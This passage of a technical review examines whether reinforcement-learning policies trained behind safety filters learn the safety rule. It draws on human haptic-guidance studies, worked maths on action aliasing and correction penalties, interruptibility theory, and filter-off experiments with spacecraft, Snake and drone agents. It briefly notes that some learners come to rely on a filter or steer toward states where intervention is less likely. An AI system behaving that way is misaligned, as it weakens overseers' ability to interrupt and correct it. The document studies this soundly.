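Guidance has sometimes led to better learning than unassisted practice. Marchal-Crespo, McHughen and colleagues (2009), in *The effect of haptic guidance, aging, and initial skill level*, trained people to steer a simulated vehicle with a robotic steering wheel that helped as needed, and measured their retention over a week. Guidance improved long-term retention for young drivers and some older ones, and Marchal-Crespo and colleagues concluded that it was more useful for people with less initial skill.

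The benefit also appeared outside a simulator. In *A robotic wheelchair trainer*, children learned to drive a wheelchair with a joystick that could guide their hands. Those who practised with guidance that gradually faded steered better on a final unassisted trial than those who practised without it. Guidance may help by teaching timing, since a driver has to begin turning before reaching a curve and a force on the joystick can signal when. The same paper cites experiments in which guidance helped people reproduce the timing of a complicated movement but not its shape. If this explanation is correct, guidance helps when it conveys something that learners would struggle to discover from their own errors.

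Even people who need help may learn less when every attempt is guided. *Effect of Physical Guidance on Learning a Tracking Task in Children* tested children with cerebral palsy who received guidance on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of attempts. On the retention test, the 75 percent group made significantly fewer errors than the 0, 25 and 100 percent groups. Occasional unguided attempts may have let these children practise the whole task themselves.

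Initial skill also mattered in the surgical experiment, where the novices who started with the best combination of speed and accuracy tended to do worst after guided practice. Oquendo and colleagues suggest that more skilled people used the guidance to perform the task, while less skilled people used it to learn the task. This explanation is tentative because the guided group had only 13 people.

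The successful cases usually involve beginners, difficult tasks, or guidance that shrinks as the learner improves. Powell describes evidence that constant guidance helps people at the very start of training, but that the advantage soon disappears. In *Progressive shared control for training in virtual environments* (2008), Li, Huegel and colleagues used a controller that adjusted its help to each person's performance. After a month, it had interfered less with performance than constant guidance. In *On the efficacy of haptic guidance schemes for human motor learning* (2009), Patoğlu, Li and O'Malley found that adjusting the help made training more effective and warned that constant help may cause dependence.

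How a machine detects errors can also matter. *Ergodic Shared Control* (Fitzsimons and Murphey, 2022) compared virtual fixtures with a hybrid controller in a timed drawing task with 24 participants. The hybrid controller passed or rejected a person's input based on the information in the whole motion, while virtual fixtures respond to the distance from a prescribed path. The hybrid controller led to better training outcomes. Blocking a learner's actions therefore does not always teach less than gentler guidance, though this comparison does not show that it is better than unassisted practice.

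Reviews of this research also favour help that adapts and keeps the learner active. *Physical guidance research*, a chapter on guiding athletes, lists adaptive guidance, light touch and guidance that learners schedule themselves among the most promising methods. Beckers and Marchal-Crespo, in a review of robot-aided training, call for more work on adaptive methods and for long-term studies of whether the skills transfer to real tasks.

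### Four predictions for filtered policies

If filtered policies learn as guided people do, four results should follow. An experimenter can test each of them by switching the filter off.

1. **Good filtered performance will not predict filter-off performance.** In the tracing and surgical experiments, guided groups looked best or close to it during practice and then did worst in at least one test without guidance. An experimenter could train many policies behind the same filter and rank them twice, once with the filter on and once with it off. The prediction fails if the two rankings largely agree.

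2. **Correction without error information will teach least.** In the experiment by Winstein and colleagues, frequent guidance led to poorer retention than frequent feedback about results. The machine version would use the same filter throughout and vary only what the algorithm receives. Policies whose training data contain no trace of the correction should commit more violations with the filter off than policies that receive a correction penalty or a record of both the proposed and the executed action.

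3. **Fading will beat sudden removal.** The month-long experiments support adjusting guidance to performance, but Lokesh and Ranganathan found no significant benefit from reducing its strength on a fixed schedule. They suspect that people had too little practice at each level before the next reduction. The human evidence therefore favours a filter that withdraws as the policy improves over one that withdraws by the clock. A fair test would give both policies the same total amount of training, because otherwise the faded policy might do better simply by practising longer.

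4. **Transfer to unpractised states will be weakest.** Frequent help led to the least accurate transfer in the experiment by Winstein and colleagues, and the guided group in the tracing experiment had trouble with the mirrored curve. A filtered policy should do worst when an experimenter starts it in states the filter kept it out of during training, such as the strip beside the wall in the corridor example.

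The first prediction has the strongest human evidence, because several experiments with different tasks found a similar pattern. The third prediction is the least certain, because studies of faded feedback have produced conflicting results.

### Where the analogy breaks

A person can feel the guiding force. A driver whose steering wheel pulls to the left learns that the car was too far to the right, even if it never leaves the lane. The driver also sees the road and senses the position of both hands, and can still use these senses when the guidance stops. A policy does not feel the correction and learns only from what its algorithm records, so filtered policies could become more dependent on the filter than people become on physical guidance.

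People also know when the guidance is gone. Williams and colleagues told their participants before practice that the later tests would include no added forces. Someone who knows this can practise more carefully, or slow down on the first unguided attempt. A policy cannot adjust like this unless its observations show whether the filter is on. If its training has ended, it also cannot learn from its first mistakes, while the novices in the surgical experiment had a whole day to adapt.

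Other differences may make policies less dependent than people. Slacking depends on a tendency to save effort, which an ordinary policy lacks unless its reward or training method creates one. People also learn from perhaps a hundred guided attempts, on top of years of experience moving their bodies, while a policy may start with no skill and practise for millions of steps. The number of attempts at which a person starts to rely on help is therefore a poor guide to when a policy might.

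A policy can also get a more precise error signal than any of the people in these experiments received. A guided person has to work out from a mixture of forces how far the intended movement was from the correct one. A filter that replaces or projects an action has exact values for both the proposed and executed actions, so a designer can record the difference at every step and train the policy on it.

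## What a policy learns from an action that was corrected

When a safety filter replaces an unsafe action proposed by the policy with a safe one, the training record usually pairs the unsafe action with the safe action's results. A small example shows what a policy learns from such records.

### A worked example of action aliasing

Suppose a vehicle's only action is its speed $a$, in metres per second, and the safe limit is $c = 0.2$. A projection filter leaves proposed speeds up to 0.2 unchanged and reduces higher ones to 0.2. The reward equals the executed speed, so the designer relies on the filter alone for safety.

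Action aliasing occurs when the filter turns different proposals into the same action. With a limit of 0.2, proposals of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 all become 0.2 and earn a reward of 0.2, the same as a proposal of exactly 0.2.

Learning algorithms usually explore by varying their actions at random. Let the policy draw each proposal from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean $m$ and a standard deviation, or spread, of $\sigma = 0.1$. Training adjusts the mean and leaves the spread alone. The policy's expected reward is $E[\min(a, c)]$, and its slope is

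$$\frac{d}{dm}\,E[\min(a,c)] = P(a < c).$$

Raising the mean by a tiny amount raises every proposal by the same amount. Proposals below the limit then earn slightly more, while proposals above it earn the same as before. The slope is therefore the share of proposals below the limit. A bell curve always has some probability below the limit, so the slope is always positive, and training keeps pushing the mean up.

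The push weakens as the mean rises, with a slope of 0.5 at the limit, 0.16 at a mean of 0.3 and about 0.001 at 0.5. If each update moves the mean by 0.01 times the slope, a mean that starts at zero reaches the limit after about 26 updates, 0.4 after about 240 and 0.5 after about 2,600. Once the mean is at 0.5, the vehicle travels at almost exactly 0.2 with the filter on and earns nearly the highest possible reward, but it would drive at two and a half times the limit if the filter were removed.

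This happens even though unsafe speeds never earn more than the limit. The policy gains from a higher mean because fewer of its random proposals fall below the limit and earn less. Moving the mean from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the average reward from 0.160 to 0.199. A policy without randomness would earn the same reward by proposing 0.5 as by proposing 0.2.

Aliasing can also keep a policy unsafe when the reward favours a safe action. Suppose the reward is now highest at a speed of 0.1, well inside the limit, but the policy's early proposals average 0.6. With the same spread, only about one proposal in 30,000 falls below the limit. The filter changes all the others to 0.2, so the data contain almost no evidence that going slower would increase the reward.

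When an action has more than one component, aliasing removes only part of the information. In the corridor example, projection cuts the speed toward the wall and leaves the forward speed alone, so the policy can still learn how fast to drive forward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) describe the general case geometrically in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Projection sends every unsafe action that lies straight out from a point on the edge of the safe set to that point. More information is lost at a corner, where two limits meet, because projection sends a wedge of proposed actions to a single action.

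### Adding a correction penalty

Designers can put the missing information back by charging the policy for each correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with a charge that grows with the square of the correction:

$$r' = r - k\,\|u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{executed}}\|^2,$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward and $k$ is a weight that the designer chooses. In the speed example, a proposal above the limit now costs $k(a-c)^2$, and the slope becomes

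$$P(a<c) \;-\; 2k\,E[\max(a-c,\,0)].$$

The first term is the same upward push as before, and the second is a downward push that grows with the average excess over the limit. The mean settles where the two cancel.

| Penalty weight $k$ | Mean proposal settles near | Proposals above the limit | Average executed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never settles | approaches 100% | approaches 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 81% | 0.19 |
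| 10 | 0.18 | 41% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 10% | 0.07 |

With a weight of 1, the policy's mean proposal is still above the limit, and the filter corrects four proposals in five. The mean reaches the limit at a weight of about 6.3 and is below it at 10. Two designers using the same filter, task and algorithm could therefore get opposite answers about internalization only because they chose different weights. At a weight of 100, the vehicle drives about two thirds slower than it safely could.

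Even the policy trained with a weight of 10 puts 41 percent of its proposals above the limit, because they still vary randomly around the mean. Engineers often turn off this variation after training and execute the mean. Without a filter, the vehicle would then drive at a steady 0.18 and never break the rule. If the engineers kept the variation, it would break the rule in about two of every five steps. A test without the filter therefore has to keep or remove the variation as the deployed system does.

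The weight that brings the mean down to the limit also depends on the spread:

$$k = \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{4\sigma}.$$

Halving the spread doubles the penalty weight needed to keep the mean inside the limit. Many algorithms reduce their random variation during training, so a penalty that is large enough early on may not be later. If the spread falls to 0.01 and the weight stays at 10, the mean settles at about 0.209. The filter again corrects 81 percent of proposals, although the average excess is only about 0.01 metres per second. This policy would therefore look much worse if judged by the number of violations than by their size.

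Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that an optimal policy trained with both the filter and the penalty would never propose an action that needs correcting. The argument holds for a policy without randomness, because it could replace any corrected proposal with the action the filter executed, leaving the vehicle's motion unchanged and avoiding the penalty. In principle, any penalty weight above zero is enough to produce this result. But the researchers also warn that the weight affects what the policy learns in practice and that its proposals are not guaranteed to be safe. In their simulated drone flights, policies trained with small weights did far worse without the filter than those trained with large ones.

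Some designers apply the same penalty to every correction, whatever its size. This works reasonably well close to the limit. A fixed penalty of 0.1 brings the mean in the example to about 0.23. But it gives almost no guidance to a policy whose proposals average 0.6, because the policy incurs the penalty nearly every time and slightly lowering the mean would hardly change that. The slope there is about −0.0001, compared with −0.8 for the squared penalty with a weight of 1. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents trained with proportional penalties often did better than those trained with fixed penalties or none.

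A policy can also learn to avoid correction without an explicit penalty if the filter's substitute action earns little reward. Suppose the filter stops the vehicle whenever a proposal exceeds the limit. An excessive proposal then earns zero instead of 0.2, and the mean settles near 0.15, inside the limit. If the filter instead picks a random speed between zero and 0.2, the mean settles near 0.23. Projection makes the smallest possible correction, so in this example it also gives the policy the least incentive to avoid correction.

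Experiments by Krasowski and colleagues fit this explanation. The researchers trained agents to balance a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. When the algorithms received the proposed actions without a penalty, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones led to higher rewards than projection did, and the filter intervened less often. The filter was active throughout, so the lower intervention rate suggests less dependence but does not show how the agents would have flown without it.

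### Recording the proposed action, the executed action or both

The designer also decides which action goes into the training data. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record a filtered step. To see what each one teaches, suppose the vehicle can choose among speeds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and that every trip lasts one step. The learning algorithm keeps a table with its estimate of the reward for each speed. After long training with a penalty weight of 1, where a penalty applies, the table would contain these values:

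| What the data record | Value of 0.1 | Value of 0.2 | Value of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Proposed action, with penalty | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Executed action | 0.1 | 0.2 | initial guess |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

If the data contain only the proposed action, the algorithm learns that 0.2 and 0.5 are equally good. This is true while the filter is on, but equal scores do not favour the safe speed, so the policy's choice may depend on how the program breaks ties. The penalty makes 0.2 score higher than 0.5.

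If the data contain only the executed action, every record describes an action the vehicle actually took. When the policy proposes 0.5 and the filter changes it to 0.2, only 0.2 is recorded. The algorithm learns accurate values for the safe speeds, but its estimate for 0.5 stays at its initial value. The fourth option creates two records from each unsafe proposal, one for the proposed action with its penalty and one for the executed action with its ordinary reward.

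Which action to record depends partly on the learning algorithm. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another controller chose, such as the filter's corrections. On-policy algorithms assume that the current policy chose every recorded action, and they compute updates from the probability the policy gave to each one. If the policy proposes speeds around 0.5 but the recorded speed is 0.2 at nearly every step, the algorithm treats 0.2 as a rare choice by the policy.

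Recording the executed action would not stop the upward drift in the Gaussian example either. A basic on-policy algorithm compares each reward with the average and moves the mean toward the actions that did better. If the data contain executed speeds, the expected gradient for the mean is the variance of those speeds divided by $\sigma^2$. This is never negative, so the mean still rises past the limit.

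In the quadrotor experiments, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, for both projection and replacement. On average, these agents also got higher rewards than agents trained without a filter. Recording the executed action, either alone or in addition to the proposed one, helped with projection but made training worse with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes the action more, so the executed action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen. Training worsened most noticeably with PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm. They recommend using the penalty where possible and recording executed actions only for off-policy algorithms, but warn that in other tasks a penalty may need careful tuning or may not work at all.

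When a mask removes unsafe actions from the list a policy chooses from, the proposed action is always the one executed, so the designer does not have to choose which to record and there is no correction to penalize.

### A filter outside or inside the policy

A designer can build the filter into the policy as the final step of its calculation, instead of placing it between the policy and the world. The learning algorithm can then calculate how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two designs and found that building the filter in can make aliasing worse, even though the algorithm can account for the filter's effect.

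They studied actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy (the actor) together with a critic that predicts how much reward will follow from an action in a given state. In many of these algorithms, the actor improves by moving its proposed action in the direction that raises the critic's prediction.

When the filter sits outside the policy, the critic receives proposed actions. A perfectly accurate critic would predict the same reward for 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, because all three have the same result. Its predictions are flat beyond the limit, so a policy proposing actions there gets no signal about which way to move. An inaccurate critic can be more helpful if it blurs the edge of this flat region, because some slope may remain for the policy to follow.

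When the filter is part of the policy, the critic receives only executed actions, so the plateau disappears. The loss moves into the filter's own derivative. In the speed example, the executed action is $\min(a, 0.2)$, which changes one for one with the proposal below the limit and not at all above it. The signal to the policy is the product

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial u_{\text{executed}}} \times \frac{\partial u_{\text{executed}}}{\partial u_{\text{proposed}}} \times \frac{\partial u_{\text{proposed}}}{\partial \theta},$$

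where $Q$ is the critic's prediction and $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. Above the limit the middle factor is zero, so the whole product is zero however good the critic is.

For the corridor vehicle, which has two speeds to set, the middle factor is a table of four derivatives called a Jacobian matrix. When the filter is limiting the speed toward the wall, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

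The 1 means that a change in the proposed forward speed still takes effect, while the zeros in the second row mean that a change in the proposed speed toward the wall has none. Such a matrix has lost rank, meaning that it passes on changes in fewer directions than the policy has actions. Blurring the critic cannot fix this, because the zeros come from the filter.

Markgraf and colleagues proved that both designs have the same best achievable performance. For one family of algorithms, which use random policies and a critic that rates states but not actions, the two designs also produce identical updates at every step. The designs differ with deterministic policies, which always propose the same action in a given state. In tests with TD3, which trains such a policy, several runs with the filter inside the policy failed to learn properly. On a quadrotor task, the average return (total reward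 per episode) was −66 with the filter inside and −49 with it outside. On a navigation task with obstacles, it was −51 with the filter inside and −34 with it outside.

When the filter is outside the policy, designers usually subtract a correction penalty from the reward. The critic then predicts future penalties along with future rewards, so the policy can learn to avoid actions that would lead to a correction several steps later.

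When gradients pass through the filter, a penalty in the reward cannot restore what is lost to the zeros in the filter's derivative matrix. Designers can instead add the squared size of the correction directly to the policy's loss. This pulls proposals toward the safe set but stops at its edge, where the correction reaches zero. It also accounts only for the current step. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a second critic, which receives the proposed action and predicts the corrections that will follow. Its signal bypasses the filter's derivative and can move proposals into the interior of the safe set. That would matter if an engineer later removed the filter, since a policy whose proposals lie exactly on the edge has no margin for error.

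They tested the remedies on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The results below are for TD3 with the filter outside the policy, without a penalty and with the largest penalty weight they tried.

| Task | Interventions, no penalty | Interventions, weight 2 | Return, no penalty | Return, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
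| Pendulum | 0.01 | 0 | −11.5 | −45.5 |
| Quadrotor | 194 | 46 | −49.4 | −42.8 |
| Obstacles | 84 | 97 | −34.2 | −48.1 |
| Building energy | 17 | 0 | −16.1 | −20.9 |

On the quadrotor task, the penalty cut interventions by three quarters, while the return improved by much less. How much more the policy trained without the penalty relied on the filter is hardly visible from the return alone. On the energy task, the penalty removed all interventions but also lowered performance. The pendulum policy hardly needed the filter even without the penalty, and the penalty made it much worse at its task.

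A stronger penalty does not always lead to safer proposals. In the obstacle results, interventions went up and the return went down. With A2C, an algorithm that uses stochastic policies, a weight of 1 raised the average number of interventions from 57 to 100. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the conflict between safety and the task, since the shortest route runs close to the obstacles. In the speed example, by contrast, a larger weight always lowers the mean. That example has one action and one step, so it leaves out how penalties affect a long sequence of decisions.

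Both remedies for a filter inside the policy also improved TD3's returns in all four tasks. In each task, the better of the two matched or beat the penalty with the filter outside. The better remedy was the second critic in three tasks and the direct charge in the obstacle task. Training with the filter inside took about 3 to 12 times as long because the algorithm had to calculate the filter's derivatives.

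Markgraf and colleagues kept the filter on throughout, so they did not test their policies without it. In their design with the filter inside the policy, the filter is the policy's last step, so removing it would leave a controller that was never trained to act alone.

### Algorithms that learn as if there were no override

Some algorithms can learn the best policy for the unfiltered world even while something keeps overriding their actions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If the algorithm treats these interruptions as part of the task, carrying boxes seems to earn at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

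Orseau and Armstrong proposed treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. The data then record that the robot chose to stop, not that going outside often fails. They proved that Q-learning, a standard off-policy algorithm, can learn the best policy for the uninterrupted task from such data.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this idea to almost any kind of override, including safety filters. The standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one more element,

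$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the policy is $\pi$. Without a filter, this is simply the probability that the policy chooses $a$. A mask sets it to zero for unsafe actions and rescales the rest. The override may depend on the whole policy, so the same framework covers a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act.

Q-learning stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward for each action in each state. After executing action $a$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it moves that estimate toward

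$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

Here $a$ is the executed action, so the reward and the next state are its true consequences. The second term assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action at the next step. The formula does not include the override $P_A$. Langlois and Everitt proved that the estimates therefore converge to the correct values for the world without an override, if the agent tries every action in every state often enough.

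They proved the same for one version of Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm that uses a next action from the current policy rather than assuming the best one. When actions can be overridden, *Virtual Sarsa* uses the next action that the policy proposes, and it learns to act as if there were no override, just as Q-learning does. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the next action that is actually carried out. If it converges, it takes account of later overrides but ignores the one that may affect the current action.

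Other methods search directly for the policy with the highest total reward. Evolution strategies, for example, try slightly different policies and favour those that earn more. They compare policies only by total reward, so anything that affects the reward, including the override, also affects the result. The best policy they can find is therefore the one that earns the most with the override in place.

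The difference shows up in Whisky-Gold, a simulated world where an agent crosses a grid four squares wide and two high to reach a goal. A bottle of whisky stands on the direct path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaces the agent's choice 90 percent of the time. The random actions mostly lead away from the goal.

| Algorithm | What it uses to judge an action | Drinks the whisky? |
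|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reward, then the best next action | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reward, then the next proposed action | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Reward, then the next executed action | No |
| Evolution strategy | Total reward of the whole policy | No |

Q-learning learns to drink the whisky because it estimates future reward as if the agent will be in full control from the next step on. It learns correctly from the drunken movements where each one leads, but its estimates never account for the loss of control. The evolution strategy avoids the whisky because policies that drink it get less total reward.

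Ignoring the override is a mistake here because drinking harms the agent, but with a safety filter, ignoring it may be what the designer wants. An algorithm that takes overrides into account can learn to rely on the filter, and some learners come to steer toward situations where intervention is less likely. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so no algorithm is right for every kind of override.

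Langlois and Everitt point out that if the data contained the proposed action, Q-learning would treat the whisky's effect as part of the world and learn to avoid it. The same algorithm can therefore learn to ignore a safety filter or to take it into account, depending on which action the designer records.

However, a policy that ignores the filter is not necessarily safe. In the speed example, the reward is just the vehicle's speed, so an algorithm that perfectly learned the best policy without a filter would learn to drive as fast as possible, which is unsafe. The theorems help only if the reward reflects the harm that the filter prevents, for example through a large penalty for a collision. The simpler reward that a filter makes possible may leave out this penalty.

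### The condition that a perfect filter breaks

Even a reward with the right penalties does not solve the problem. The convergence theorems require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and only executed actions count. A perfect filter never lets the agent execute an unsafe action, so the agent cannot learn the penalty for a collision from experience.

Suppose driving at 0.5 would cause a collision with a penalty of 10. The filter changes every proposal of 0.5 to 0.2, and the training data contain only the executed action, so the estimate for 0.5 never changes from its initial value. If that value is zero, the policy comes to prefer 0.2, which earns more reward, and it passes the filter-off test in that state. If the designer instead starts all estimates at 1, a common way to encourage exploration, the policy keeps proposing 0.5 because its estimate remains the highest.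 The filter and the training data could be identical in both cases, with only the initial value making the policy safe in one and unsafe in the other.

Large neural networks do not store a separate estimate for each action, so their estimates for untried actions depend on how they extrapolate from tried ones. If rewards rise steadily up to the filter's limit, a network may predict that they keep rising beyond it. Markgraf and colleagues note that a critic trained only on safe actions does not learn meaningful values outside the safe set. The same problem applies to states that the filter never lets the system enter.

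Ordinary exploration does not fix this. A common method makes the agent pick a random action at, say, one step in ten, so that it eventually tries every action. Behind a filter, the agent will eventually propose every action, but the filter will still stop the unsafe ones from taking effect. Langlois and Everitt acknowledge that no general rule for choosing actions guarantees enough exploration once something else can modify those actions.

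Orseau and Armstrong dealt with the condition by making interruptions imperfect. In their theory, an interruption takes effect only with a certain probability, which rises toward 1 as training continues. One schedule they proved sufficient sets this probability at step $t$ to

$$1 - \frac{c'}{\log t},$$

where $c'$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With the constant at 1, about 7 percent of attempted interruptions would still fail after a million steps. A smaller constant reduces the number of failures, but it also means that the agent gets less experience of what happens without the interruption. For a robot that sometimes gets wet in the rain, a designer might accept this. For a vehicle that would hit someone, the failures would be the very accidents that the filter is there to prevent.

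## Experiments that switch the filter off after training

Some designers treat a safety filter as a temporary training aid. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), which describes a filter for agents with unreliable perception, states that "once an optimal policy is learned, the shield may be discarded". Several research groups have tested this idea by running trained policies without their filter. Some policies behaved as before, and others failed almost completely. Most of the difference seems to come from whether breaking the safety rule helped with the task and whether training penalized the policy for needing correction.

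### Spacecraft docking behind four kinds of filter

Hamilton and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, filter, training method and learning algorithm. Each of the ten used a different random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a training run.

In the main task, a small spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces a speed limit that tightens on approach, from about 0.5 metres per second at 150 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. The basic reward is given for getting closer and for docking. Arriving too fast counts as a crash, but there is no penalty for speeding on the way.

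Two of the filters use a backup controller, and the other two use projection. In each pair, one filter checks safety with a formula worked out in advance, and the other simulates the backup controller forward from the current state. The table gives results for PPO, the on-policy algorithm discussed earlier, on the two-dimensional version of the task.

| Filter in training | Correction penalty | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps over the limit per flight, filter off |
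|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, formula | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Backup, formula | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Backup, simulation | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Backup, simulation | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Projection, formula | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Projection, formula | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| Projection, simulation | No | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Projection, simulation | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

Projection without a penalty produced the best docking rates with the filter on and the worst with it off. Flight times help explain why. With the formula-based projection filter, a flight lasted 327 steps on average, and the filter intervened in 288 of them. A craft that starts 125 metres away and flies at the speed limit needs about 310 one-second steps, so the policies were evidently pushing forward almost all the time while the filter held them at the limit. Without the filter, the same policies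 finished in 137 steps, were speeding for 127 of them, and usually failed to dock. This is the same upward drift as in the speed example, but in a more realistic task.

In the first row, by contrast, the agents docked about as often without the filter as with it, and their return rose, but they broke the speed limit on two-thirds of steps. Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its return and success drop significantly without the filter. By that test these agents were independent, although they had not learned the safety rule.

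PPO agents trained without a filter or a safety penalty also broke the speed limit, for 126 to 144 steps per flight. In this task, the policies trained with the filter did not learn the speed limit, but their violations are not evidence that the filter made them speed more.

### When the penalty helped, and when chance did

In the two-dimensional task, the penalty almost eliminated speeding for only one of the four filters. It worked for more filters in the three-dimensional task. Agents trained with three of the four spent an average of one to six steps over the speed limit and docked about 90 percent of the time, whether the filter was on or off. The fourth filter, simulated projection, made docking nearly impossible. Even agents trained without it fell from 80 percent success to 3 percent when it was switched on.

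The size of the penalty may be part of the explanation. Each intervention subtracted only 0.001 from the reward, so 200 of them took 0.2 off a flight that could earn 1 for docking. The penalty settings also subtracted at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit, which a perfect filter would never allow. But with the formula-based backup filter, agents trained without a penalty had an average evaluation score of −22.5 with the filter on, while a clean docking was worth a little over 2. Only the larger penalty could produce a score that low, so the craft was probably over the limit on many filtered steps. This was the only filter whose penalty worked in two dimensions, and it may have taught agents the limit partly because it let them break it. That can't be the full explanation, because the formula-based projection filter also seems to have let agents speed, and training with its penalty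 still left 153 steps of speeding. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of penalty size to future work.

Another proposed reason for the better results with backup controllers is that they step in only at the last moment, so the agent explores more freely and collects more varied data. Projection nudges the agent away from the boundary earlier and more often.

Chance also mattered, because some seeds within a single combination produced dependent agents and others did not. Hamilton and colleagues therefore answer their own question about dependence with "sometimes". They also trained a comparison group with the penalty for speeding but no filter, and repeated this training for each filter type. In the two-dimensional task, the group's docking rate when tested without a filter ranged from 68 to 93 percent across these repeats. Smaller differences between the filters could therefore easily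 be accidental, but the gap between 155 steps of speeding and one is too large to be.

Hamilton and colleagues also report that dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC, an off-policy algorithm. That comparison is weak because SAC agents trained with a filter docked in at most 6 percent of two-dimensional flights even with the filter on, so removing it could not lower their success rate by much.

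The third task was to keep a pendulum within one radian (57 degrees) of upright for 200 steps. Nearly all the policies did this equally well with and without the filter, which hardly ever intervened. The reward was highest with the pendulum upright, well away from the limit, so policies that learned the task also learned to be safe. The exceptions were the policies trained with PPO on executed instead of proposed actions, which lasted all 200 steps with the filter but only 65 on average without it. In docking, the same training method failed almost completely with or without the filter.

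### Shielded agents in a game of Snake

The agents in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) played a two-player version of the computer game Snake. The snakes race through a maze of corridors to eat the apples of their own colour. A snake that runs into the other's body or its own loses, so a player can also win by cutting the opponent off. At each crossing, the shield calculates the probability that each corridor will lead to a crash within a set number of steps, and blocks any corridor where that probability is above a threshold.

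An agent behind an ordinary shield is never penalized for a blocked corridor, so Könighofer and colleagues also built an *informed shield*. When the agent reaches a crossing, the learning algorithm receives a reward of −100 for every corridor the shield blocks there, the same as for losing a game. This gives more information than a correction penalty, which applies only to the action the policy proposed.

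The agent in the hardest test earned 10 points for an apple and 100 for a win, which encouraged it to get dangerously close to the other snake to attack it. After 270,000 training steps, each resulting policy played 1,000 games without the shield and 1,000 with it.

| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield, 1% risk threshold | 698 | 906 |
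| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the differences between the four policies were small enough that they could be due to chance. Without it, the policy trained behind the ordinary shield lost 208 of its wins, while the one trained unshielded lost 43. Results from the shielded games alone could not have predicted this, much as practice scores did not predict unguided performance in the tracing and surgical experiments.

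The strict informed shield recovered a little under half of the gap between ordinary shielding and no shielding. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty arrives too early for the agent to understand it easily. An unshielded agent loses 100 points when it hits something, and can then learn which earlier moves tend to lead to collisions. The informed shield penalizes entering a corridor that could lead to a crash several moves later, depending on where the other snake goes. The agent has to work out from the layout of the board why that corridor was bad, without seeing the crash it could have led to.

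The fixed penalty probably made this harder. With a 1 percent threshold, a corridor with a 2 percent risk of a crash gets the same penalty as a certain crash, though an unshielded agent that took it would lose the 100 points only about once in fifty tries. Raising the threshold to 50 percent avoids penalizing small risks but also leaves many substantial ones unpenalized, and the agent trained that way did worse without the shield.

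Könighofer and colleagues also trained a more cautious agent, which earned more for apples and nothing for cutting off the opponent. Training with the strict informed shield clearly reduced this agent's crashes in unshielded play, while training with the ordinary shield or the permissive informed one did not. The agent trained without a shield was still the safest. The researchers conclude that a policy trained with a shield should keep using it.

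Each policy's win rate is fairly precise because it was measured over 1,000 games. But the table appears to compare one trained policy per setting, and the docking results show that outcomes can depend heavily on the seed. The ranking of the two informed shields is therefore less certain than the general pattern, which held for both the reckless and the cautious agent.

### A drone that could not fly its route alone

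Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the size of the correction penalty, which makes their experiment especially useful. A simulated quadrotor had five seconds to fly a figure-eight. At each of 250 steps it could earn up to 1 point, according to the formula

$$r = \exp(-2d^2),$$

where $d$ is its distance in metres from where it should be. The researchers trained five PPO policies at each penalty weight behind a predictive filter, then tested them from 100 starting points. The table shows the average return, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. The returns leave out all penalties, so they measure only how well the drone followed the route.

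| Penalty weight | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 |
| 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 |
| 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 |
| 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 |

A return of 214 corresponds to staying about 28 cm from the reference point throughout, and a return of 31 to being about a metre away. With a weight of 1 or less, the policy could no longer follow the route once the filter was removed.

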